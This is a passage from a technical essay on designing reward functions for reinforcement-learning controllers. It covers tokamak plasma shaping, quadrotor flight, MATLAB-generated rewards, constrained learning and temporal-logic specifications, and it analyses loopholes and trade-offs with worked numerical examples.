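The conversion from error to reward also matters. An error at or below the "good" threshold earns the full reward of 1, and an error at the "bad" threshold earns 0.1. The original thresholds were 0.005 and 0.05, presumably in metres. On a task that only required holding a fixed shape, training with these thresholds left an average boundary error of 0.57 cm in simulation, just above the 0.5 cm at which the reward stops increasing. With thresholds of 0 and 0.025, where any error lowers the reward, the boundary error fell by 65% to 0.20 cm. Tightening the thresholds gradually during training left an error of 0.49 cm.

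In the second, harder task, the policy had to form a "snowflake" plasma by bringing together two X-points, places where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section is zero. The simulated results are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Current error | Boundary error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.85% | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm |
| Original reward, trained for longer | 0.50% | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm |
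| Original reward, then tighter X-point thresholds | 0.72% | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm |
| Tighter X-point thresholds from the start | 6.14% | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because both include extra training. The tighter thresholds reduced the X-point error by almost half, while the current and boundary errors rose. These increases were not statistically significant, but one would expect them when errors in a single criterion are penalized more heavily. In the last row, training with the same thresholds failed because the policy started far from the snowflake shape, where the narrow reward gave almost no indication of how to improve.

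The gains carried over only partly to the real tokamak. On the fixed-shape task in simulation, the tighter reward halved the boundary error, from 0.35 cm with an updated baseline to 0.18 cm. In the real discharges, its error was larger than the baseline's, at 0.86 cm compared with 0.70 cm. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precisely trained policy was less robust to this.

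On the snowflake task, the X-point error in real discharges fell from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, a reduction of 52%, although the text gives 59.7%. The earlier discharge came from the 2022 study, so the improved training software may also have contributed. The boundary error rose slightly, and the plasma became unstable and was lost 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so neither comparison can separate the effect of the reward from ordinary variation between discharges.

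Later tokamak projects differ in how many criteria they combine in the reward. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) merges distances in shape and position into one reward, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the match worsens. Xing and colleagues rewarded only the decrease in vertical error on EXL-50U. Their policy has since held the plasma stable in more than ten real discharges. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable with that of PID control, and it used less actuator effort than PID even though the reward had no term for effort. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) extends learned control on the same machine beyond vertical position. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*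 (2026) cites similar work on the EAST and HL-3 tokamaks.

### Three flying styles from one reward structure

*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* uses its two-width, bell-shaped rewards to train three policies for a simulated Crazyflie: a baseline, a faster "acrobatic" one and a slower "inspection" one. Each reward sums terms for horizontal position, height, speed and orientation, adds a small bonus for every step the flight continues, and subtracts a penalty for changes in the motor commands. A trial ends early if the quadrotor exceeds certain limits.

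The main settings are below, where x is the horizontal distance from the target in metres and v is the speed.

| Setting | Acrobatic | Baseline | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position reward, divided by 0.25 | 0.6·exp(−4x²) + 0.4·exp(−20x²) | 0.6·exp(−0.5x²) + 0.4·exp(−20x²) | 0.6·exp(−4x²) + 0.4·exp(−150x²) |
| Speed reward | 0.08·exp(−0.5v²) | 0.1·exp(−v²) | 0.15·exp(−1.5v²) |
| Weight on command changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
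| Speed that ends the trial | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rotation rate that ends the trial | 530 | 530 | 115 |

In 100 tests from random starting points, the acrobatic policy settled fastest and the inspection policy slowest. The paper shows the settling times only in a chart. For all three policies, at least three quarters of the tests had no overshoot in position, though yaw (the direction the quadrotor faces) overshot more. Steady-state errors stayed within the required 2%.

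These results show that one reward structure can produce different speeds of response, but they don't show which setting was responsible. The speed limit alone varies fivefold. Ending a trial early also acts as a heavy penalty, because the policy loses the reward from the remaining steps, up to 0.8 points per step for the baseline. Some differences that look like effects of the reward weights may therefore come from these limits.

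The inspection policy's speed limit is also hard to reconcile with the test results. If it is 0.2 metres per second, a quadrotor that starts more than 2 metres away can't arrive within the 10-second test. About a fifth of the random starting points are that far away horizontally, yet the paper reports that every test met the expected settling time. The limit may apply only during training, or be in different units.

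### Rewards generated from a specification

Instead of choosing terms by hand, an engineer can generate a reward from an existing specification. MathWorks' *generateRewardFunction* documents a MATLAB tool that does this for limits on a step response. In its example, the output has to rise from 1 to 2 within these bounds:

| Time after the step | Lowest allowed output | Highest allowed output |
|---|---|---|
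| 0 to 2 s | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| 2 to 5 s | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| After 5 s | 1.98 | 2.02 |

At each moment, the generated function returns a negative reward if the output is outside the bounds. By default, the penalty is the same size however large the violation, and its weight is 1. The documentation calls the result "a starting point for reward design", and the user can adjust both the weight and the type of penalty.

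MathWorks' *Generate Reward Function from a Model Verification Block*, a worked example with a water tank, changes both defaults. It sets the weight to 10 and makes the penalty quadratic, so the penalty grows with the square of the violation. The example gives no reason for the changes, but a constant penalty gives a learner no credit for moving from far outside the bounds to just outside them. A quadratic penalty shrinks as the learner gets closer, though it is very small for small violations. With a weight of 10, a controller that ends 3% off target, one percentage point outside the band, is penalized only 0.001 per step.

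This example uses TD3 and stops training when a test run scores 0, which means the response met every bound. A score of 0 doesn't distinguish between responses that meet the bounds. For a second-order response with a natural frequency of 2 radians per second, every damping ratio from 0.6 to 1.3 scores 0, although the overshoot ranges from 9.5% to none. The reward also doesn't include the pump voltage, so a policy could switch the pump constantly and still score 0.

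The bounds also change with time, but the policy observes only the current error and the last five target values, which cover half a second. These inputs don't indicate whether the wide or the narrow band applies. A response that enters the narrow band early and stays there still satisfies all the bounds and gets a perfect score.

The same tool can convert the cost function of a model predictive controller into a reward function. The generated code squares the weights, so output weights of 10 and 1 count as 100 and 1 in the reward. An engineer who adjusts the original weights without noticing this could easily set the wrong trade-off between the outputs. The reward function also uses only current values, not the controller's predictions.

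### Whether extra terms create new loopholes

Some designers worry that each new term gives the learner another way to score well without doing the task. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a weighted sum generally remains hackable, so adding terms can't rule out gaming, but it can reduce the harm.

In the overshoot example, even a badly chosen weight on M is much better than none. Suppose the designer's true preference is to minimize ISE + 1.15·M, but the designer doesn't know the right weight. Training on ISE alone gives a total 0.078 above the minimum. The excess is 0.017 with a weight of 0.5 (less than half the right one), 0.009 with a weight of 2, and 0.043 with a weight of 5.

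Terms that conflict with the task itself are riskier. In the tank model of the previous section, holding the water at 20 cm takes 5 V. If the reward at each step is

−((error in cm)² + (voltage in V)²)

the best resting point over a long trial is 4.7 V, which leaves the water 1.2 cm too low. The added term has created a steady-state error that better training would not remove. A penalty on changes in voltage avoids this problem, because it is zero whenever the voltage is constant. The ore-mill cost and the quadrotor rewards both use changes for their penalties.

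In the closest documented cases, Engel and Babuška's robot arm stopped short of its target under a velocity penalty, and Zhang, Wang and Gao saw stalling when the velocity weights were large.

The quadrotor rewards have a similar loophole. Under the baseline reward, a quadrotor that hovers level and motionless at the right height, but 2 metres to the side of its target, earns 0.57 of a possible 0.80 points per step. The trained policies still flew to the target, so the remaining 0.23 points were evidently enough incentive. A designer can find such loopholes before training by calculating what an idle controller would earn.

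## Stating requirements as limits, priorities and formulas

A fixed weight of 1.15 on overshoot leads to 5% overshoot on the standard second-order system and 9% on a plant half as fast. A designer who needs overshoot to stay below 5% on both can give the learner that limit instead of a weight. Other methods start from a settling deadline, a ranking of requirements or a logical formula. All of them still have to turn the requirement into a number for the learner to maximise.

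### A weight that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one return while keeping others within bounds. In the second-order example, the task could be to minimise ISE while the overshoot M stays at or below 0.05. A common method gives the violation a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and has the learner minimise

ISE + λ·(M − 0.05)

After some training, the software measures the overshoot and updates the multiplier:

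λ ← max(0, λ + η·(M − 0.05))

The multiplier rises while overshoot is above 5%, falls while overshoot is below 5%, and never becomes negative. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose η is 5 and λ starts at zero. The learner minimises ISE alone and ends at ζ = 0.5, with 16.3% overshoot. This exceeds the limit by 0.113, so λ rises to 5 × 0.113 = 0.565. With this weight the best damping ratio is 0.607, and overshoot falls to 9.1%. Later updates work the same way.

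| Updates | Multiplier λ | Best damping ratio ζ | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.607 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.657 | 6.5% |
| Many | 1.15 | 0.690 | 5.0% |

On the plant that is half as fast, the same rule would raise λ to about 2.3, and overshoot would again end at 5%. These figures assume that the learner finds the best damping ratio before each update. Even then, with a step size of η = 50, each update overcorrects, and overshoot keeps swinging between about 2.5% and 7.5%.

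A fixed penalty can also enforce the limit if it applies only to the excess, max(0, M − 0.05). In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a result of this kind for a version of PPO. The penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if the penalty weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. In the example, any weight above 1.15 gives exactly 5% overshoot, and a weight of 5 would also be enough for the slower plant. But designers rarely know the multiplier in advance, and Ni and colleagues warn that very large penalties make training numerically unstable.

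A limit can also select a compromise that no weighted sum can reach, although the multiplier method may fail to find it. The three controllers A, B and C from the previous section have cost pairs (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). If the second cost may not exceed 0.6, B is the best of the three. But the weighted sum is lowest for A when the multiplier is below 1 and for C when it is above 1. Training would alternate between A and C, which can meet the limit on average but not in every trial.

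The same problem affects overshoot, because constrained learning usually bounds an expected return, which is an average over trials. If nine responses in ten overshoot by 2% and the other overshoots by 32%, the average is 5%. On a 10 cm step, that 32% overshoot sends the water 3.2 cm past the target.

One remedy is to assign a penalty of 1 to every response that overshoots by more than 5%, and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is then the share of responses that break the limit, and the designer can require this share to be below 1%. However, an overshoot of 6% now gets the same penalty as one of 60%. Checking the requirement also takes many trials. Even after 100 responses without a violation, the true share could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

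### A return that shows whether the plant has settled

De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, build a settling deadline and a permitted steady-state error into the reward itself. The designer chooses three things:

- a goal region around the target, whose size is the steady-state error allowed
- a deadline of K steps for entering the region
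- a permanence time of P steps, before which the plant must not leave the region

The method takes any bounded reward and adds a bonus b for each step that ends inside the region and a penalty for leaving it. It also supplies a threshold σ. If the discounted return of a run is above σ, the run entered the region in time and stayed there for the permanence time.

The reason is easiest to see when the original reward is zero. A run that enters at step k and then stays earns b·γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). If the designer sets b = σ(1−γ)/γ^K, this return becomes

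σ·γ^(k−1−K)

which is above σ for every k up to K and never above it for a later entry. Discounting distorted the objective in earlier examples, but here it acts as the clock.

For the water tank, a deadline of 150 seconds is 75 steps of 2 seconds. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 100, the bonus is 2.125 per step. The goal region is a circle of radius 0.02 in error and speed, with error measured as a fraction of the step change and time scaled so that the natural frequency is 1. The response with ζ = 0.7 enters the region at step 65 and scores 111.7. The response with ζ = 0.5 enters at step 86 and scores 90.4, which is below the threshold.

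Including speed in the region matters because a single exit before the permanence time counts as failure. With ζ = 0.7, the water level passes through the 2% band before peaking at 4.6%, so this response would fail if the region were defined by level alone, even though it settles in time. A response that enters the circle can't leave it, because the sum of squared error and squared speed never increases in the second-order system.

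The exit penalty must outweigh all the reward a run could otherwise collect, even after discounting shrinks the penalty for a late exit. With a permanence time of 200 steps, the tank's exit penalty must be at least 829, compared with a bonus of about 2.

The theory assumes a deterministic plant and a fixed starting state. The bonus must also be large enough that the worst step inside the region earns at least as much as the best step outside. Under these conditions, if any policy has a return above σ, the optimal policy does too and therefore meets the requirements. Whether such a policy exists depends on the plant. For example, De Lellis and colleagues point out that no policy can meet the deadline if the plant can't reach the region within K steps, even at its greatest possible movement per step.

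The test also works for a policy that is not optimal. An engineer can run the policy once from the starting state and compare the return with σ. A return above σ proves that the run met the requirements, but a return below σ may prove nothing, because an acceptable run can miss the threshold if the original reward varies. The test adds little if the engineer has a record of the run and can read the settling time from it directly. A learner's own estimate of the return can replace the run, but only if the estimate's error is smaller than its distance from σ. Convergence proofs support this use for learners that store values in a table, but not for deep networks.

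De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and landing a small spacecraft on a pad (Lunar Lander). They used Q-learning, which keeps its value estimates in a table, to control the pendulum, and Double DQN, a related method that uses a neural network, to control the lander.

| Setting or result | Pendulum | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 500 steps | 500 steps |
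| Permanence time | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Threshold σ | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Bonus per step inside | about 15,200 | about 3,040 |
| Penalty for leaving | about 35 billion | about 6.9 billion |
| Training sessions that met the requirements | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The pendulum requirement was loose enough that a motionless pendulum could lean by 24° and still count as upright, because the goal region had a radius of 0.42 in angle and angular velocity. The returns recorded during training fell billions below zero as the policy improved, so an engineer who watched only the training curve would have stopped a successful run. The returns fell because the better policy reached the region sooner, which gave the random actions used for exploration more chances to knock the pendulum out and trigger the penalty.

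For the lander, training episodes ended as soon as the craft had landed, so the learner never risked the exit penalty. The reported training returns rise above 12,000, which a single landing bonus of 3,040 can't explain, so they presumably include bonuses for the time after landing as well. De Lellis and colleagues acknowledge that such large, rare rewards can make learning harder for deep networks.

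### Weights with proven bounds

Ni and colleagues keep the weighted sum but prove how large its weights may be. Their problem is to reach a goal without breaking a limit on the way, at the lowest total cost. With the signs arranged so that every weight is positive or zero, the reward is

α·(goal reached) + β·(guidance) − λ·(limit broken) − m·(cost)

The guidance term grows as the agent nears the goal. A trial ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks the limit or runs out of time, and the return has no discounting. The policy with the best return solves the original problem if

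λ > α, β = 0 and m < α/τ

where τ is the highest total cost of a run under some policy that already meets the constraints. A run by that policy earns α and loses less than α in costs, so its return is positive. Running out of time earns nothing, and breaking the limit loses more than the goal is worth. Successful runs therefore outrank failures, and the cheapest successful run ranks first.

Under these conditions, the designer doesn't know τ, and the learner may never find the goal without guidance. Ni and colleagues start with easier problems. The learner practises reaching the goal quickly, first without the limit and then with a gradually stricter one. The resulting policy provides an estimate of τ and a starting point for the final stage.

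In their test, three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks in as few moves as possible while staying at least 0.3 units apart. They set α to 10, λ to 10.5 and m to 0.12. Since the three agents can make at most 75 moves in a trial, the movement penalty is at most 9 points, less than the 10 points for success. They then changed one weight at a time.

| Changed weight | Conditions still met | Effect |
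|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.05 | No | More collisions |
| λ = 105 | Yes | No fewer successes in avoiding collisions, but more moves |
| m = 1.2 | No | More failures to cover the landmarks |
| m = 0.012 | Yes | Number of moves did not fall |
| β = 0.35 | No | More failures and more moves |

The second and fourth rows show that a theorem about the best policy does not guarantee good training results. Penalties of 10.5 and 105 both satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the trained agents did worse with 105. Ni and colleagues suggest that severe penalties lead the learner to neglect other goals. A very small movement cost also leaves the best policy unchanged, but provides little incentive to find that policy.

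The theorem covers only plants without noise, and each curve comes from three training runs. The earlier training stages also don't strictly follow the theory. For those stages, a second theorem allows a guidance weight of up to about 0.0013 with the published settings, but the experiments used 0.035.

### Putting requirements in order

A designer may be sure that safety comes before comfort but unable to give their relative weights. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) generate a reward from such an order in *HPRS*. Their method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort. An early version appeared in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021).

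Every requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. A safety score is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other scores fall gradually from 1 as the violation grows. With one safety score S, one target score T and several comfort scores C₁, C₂ and so on, the potential of a state is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + …)

For the tank, S is 1 while the water is below the rim, and T falls from 1 at the edge of the 2% band to 0 at an error of 10 cm. A single comfort score, C, measures how smoothly the pump runs. With a 5 cm error and C = 0.5, the potential is 1 + 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.77. With the water on target and the same C, it is 2.5. With the water over the rim, it is 0 for any value of C. Comfort therefore counts for more as the water nears its target, without the designer setting any weights.

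The learner receives

R + Ψ(next state) − Ψ(current state)

where R is 1 for a step that ends on target and 0 otherwise. Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the best policy for R alone remains the best policy for the full reward.

The proof also implies that, without discounting, comfort along the way adds nothing to the return, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do in the tokamak reward for progress. A rough ride that spends as many steps on target scores as well as a smooth one. However, Berducci and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in training on at least four of their tasks, and with that discount factor each intermediate state adds a hundredth of its potential to the return. A step on target earns 1 point, so comfort then works roughly as a tie-breaker. This may account for some of the improved comfort they report, although the extra feedback can also steer learning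 in other ways.

They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including two driving tasks and two walking robots. One was a pole on a cart with an obstacle hanging over the track. Keeping the pole upright was the comfort requirement, but an upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart had to let the pole drop to pass underneath. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they used the score

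F = safety + target/2 + comfort/4

Safety and target are each 1 or 0 for a whole episode, and comfort is the average share of steps on which the comfort requirements hold. A score of 1.5 or more therefore means the policy was safe and reached its target.

Berducci and colleagues report that agents trained with HPRS learned faster and scored higher than agents trained with rewards based on temporal logic or fixed weights. However, the score F ranks behaviour by the same priorities as the HPRS reward, so it favours HPRS over methods designed for other trade-offs. They also report that comfort requirements helped when they agreed with the safety and target requirements, and that policies ignored the comfort requirements when they conflicted. The method also worked in two experiments with small real racing cars.

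### One formula for overshoot and settling time

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express limits that apply at different times. For a unit step on the second-order system, a designer might require

always (y ≤ 1.05) and, from t = 7 on, always (|y − 1| ≤ 0.02)

For the tank, t = 7 is 140 seconds. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) proposed using such formulas in place of hand-written rewards, partly because learners exploit badly written ones.

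A formula is either true or false for a given response, which gives a learner little guidance. Robustness replaces this result with a graded score. Each inequality is scored by its margin, such as 1.05 − y. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. A positive score means that the response satisfies the formula.

| Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot part | Settling part | Robustness |
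|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.113 | −0.007 | −0.113 |
| 0.7 | +0.004 | +0.015 | +0.004 |

With ζ = 0.5, the output peaks at 1.163 and later dips 2.7% below the target, just after the deadline. The output fails both parts of the requirement, but only the overshoot affects the score. Removing the late dip without changing the peak would not improve the score, so the learner gets information only from the peak.

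Taking the smaller margin also compares quantities in different units. Kapoor and colleagues required a cart to stay within 0.1 units of the centre and its pole within 12° of upright. The robustness score can't exceed 0.1, which is the position margin when the cart is centred. If the angle is measured in radians, the pole can then lean by 6° without lowering the score. Dividing each margin by its limit would make the two comparable, but the designer would be choosing weights again.

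Robustness also depends on the past. Suppose the water is on target and motionless at t = 10. Its score is −0.113 if it overshot by 16.3% earlier, and +0.004 if it overshot by 4.6%. A policy that observes only the current level can't distinguish these cases. For this formula, adding the elapsed time and the worst margins so far to the observation would be enough, much as adding the running peak turned overshoot into an ordinary return. Formulas with nested conditions need more memory. For example, if the level must return within 20 seconds whenever it leaves the band, each departure starts its own deadline.

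### A memory for unfinished deadlines

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) tracks such deadlines without storing the whole past. It translates the formula into a timed automaton, a set of modes with rules for moving between them. When the level leaves the band, the automaton adds an entry with a fresh clock to a list. If the level returns in time, the entry moves to an accepting mode; otherwise, it moves to a rejecting one. The policy observes the list and the plant's state, so the current observation is again enough to predict the reward.

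The reward at each step is a small amount r multiplied by the share of the list that is in accepting modes. Bozkurt and colleagues treat each measurement as slightly noisy to retain some information about margins. A level just inside a limit then counts as only partly inside, so the learner has an incentive to stay farther from the limit.

They compared this method with policies that received the robustness score as a reward at every step and could also use either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a recurrent network's memory. The five simulated tasks were a cart-pole, three robot arms and a robot hand. In each, a position x had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit.

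On the easier version, the reward machines quickly reached 100% satisfaction and beat the alternatives on every task except one of the robot arms, where they were competitive with the reward machines. On the harder version, the alternatives got much worse, while the reward machines satisfied the formula in all or nearly all trials. The results are averages over five training runs of 400,000 steps. Because the methods differed in both reward and memory, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The published curves also show only the highest recent value, which hides temporary failures.

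Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, but a policy that still has to reach x > 3 earns less at first. The guarantee therefore does not cover the tested tasks, however well the policies performed. The list also has a fixed capacity, which was 50 entries in the experiments. Once it is full, the software discards new entries and the policy permanently loses the reward attached to them.

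### Rewarding distance from a moving boundary

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), by Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, removes the formula from training altogether. Before training, separate software computes a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. The software shapes it so that any path inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a single output with lower bound l(t) and upper bound u(t), the reward is proportional to

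min(y − l(t), u(t) − y)

This is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest in the middle. The policy needs only the state of the plant and the elapsed time, not a record of the past.

The shape of the tube now determines the response. The simplest tube for the step requirement runs from 0 to 1.05 until t = 7, and from 0.98 to 1.02 afterwards. Its middle is at 0.525 before the deadline, so this reward encourages the controller to hold the water about halfway up and then raise it quickly. A tube that narrows gradually around a sensible path avoids this, but someone has to choose the path.

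Jagabathula and colleagues tried the method on three systems.

| System | Time to compute the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot visiting two regions | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart-pole swinging up, then moving to two positions | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

They report that the policies satisfied all three formulas. On the spacecraft, an earlier controller computed directly from the tube exceeded the actuator's limit, while the learned policy stayed within it. They give no success rates over repeated training runs.

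The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds. Leaving the tube doesn't necessarily violate the formula, since the tube is stricter than the formula requires. But the reward lets a policy make up for time outside the tube with time well inside it. For tubes with box-shaped cross-sections, the reward also adds the margins of different variables, so it is still positive when the pole angle is 0.1 outside its bounds and the cart position is 0.3 inside, if both have the same weight. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart's smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely at the boundary, but concede that the method can't yet guarantee safety.

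### Ways to meet a specification and still disappoint

The step formula above limits overshoot and settling time but does not reward speed. With the natural frequency fixed at 1, the highest possible robustness is about 0.02, at a damping ratio of about 0.93. The output then first reaches the target at t = 7.3 (146 seconds on the tank), compared with 3.3 (66 seconds) for ζ = 0.7. A learner that maximised robustness would more than double the rise time to gain a margin of less than 0.02. A designer who expected a quick response would see this as gaming, although the controller meets every written requirement.

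The formula also omits pump voltage. Omitting a criterion doesn't always worsen performance on it, however. In another of Kapoor and colleagues' tests, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the formula required only that it eventually reach the top. The usual reward for this task also penalises engine force, but their controller still achieved the usual passing score.

When a limit conflicts with the main objective, constrained learning stops exactly at the limit, because any margin would worsen the score. In the multiplier example, training ends at ζ = 0.690 with 5.0% overshoot, but overshoot rises to 6.5% if the real plant has 5% less damping than the model. Training to a limit of 3.5% instead would keep the real plant's overshoot just below 5% and raise ISE by only about 2%. The designer has to estimate the modelling error to choose that margin.

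Even a comfortable margin applies only to the conditions used in training and testing. The guarantee from De Lellis and colleagues covers a single starting state. In the linear model of the tank, doubling the step to 20 cm raises the initial voltage from 8.1 V to 13.75 V, beyond the pump's limit. Error can then accumulate, as it did in the underwater vehicle's LQI controller, and cause more overshoot than the linear model predicts, which tests on 10 cm steps would not reveal.
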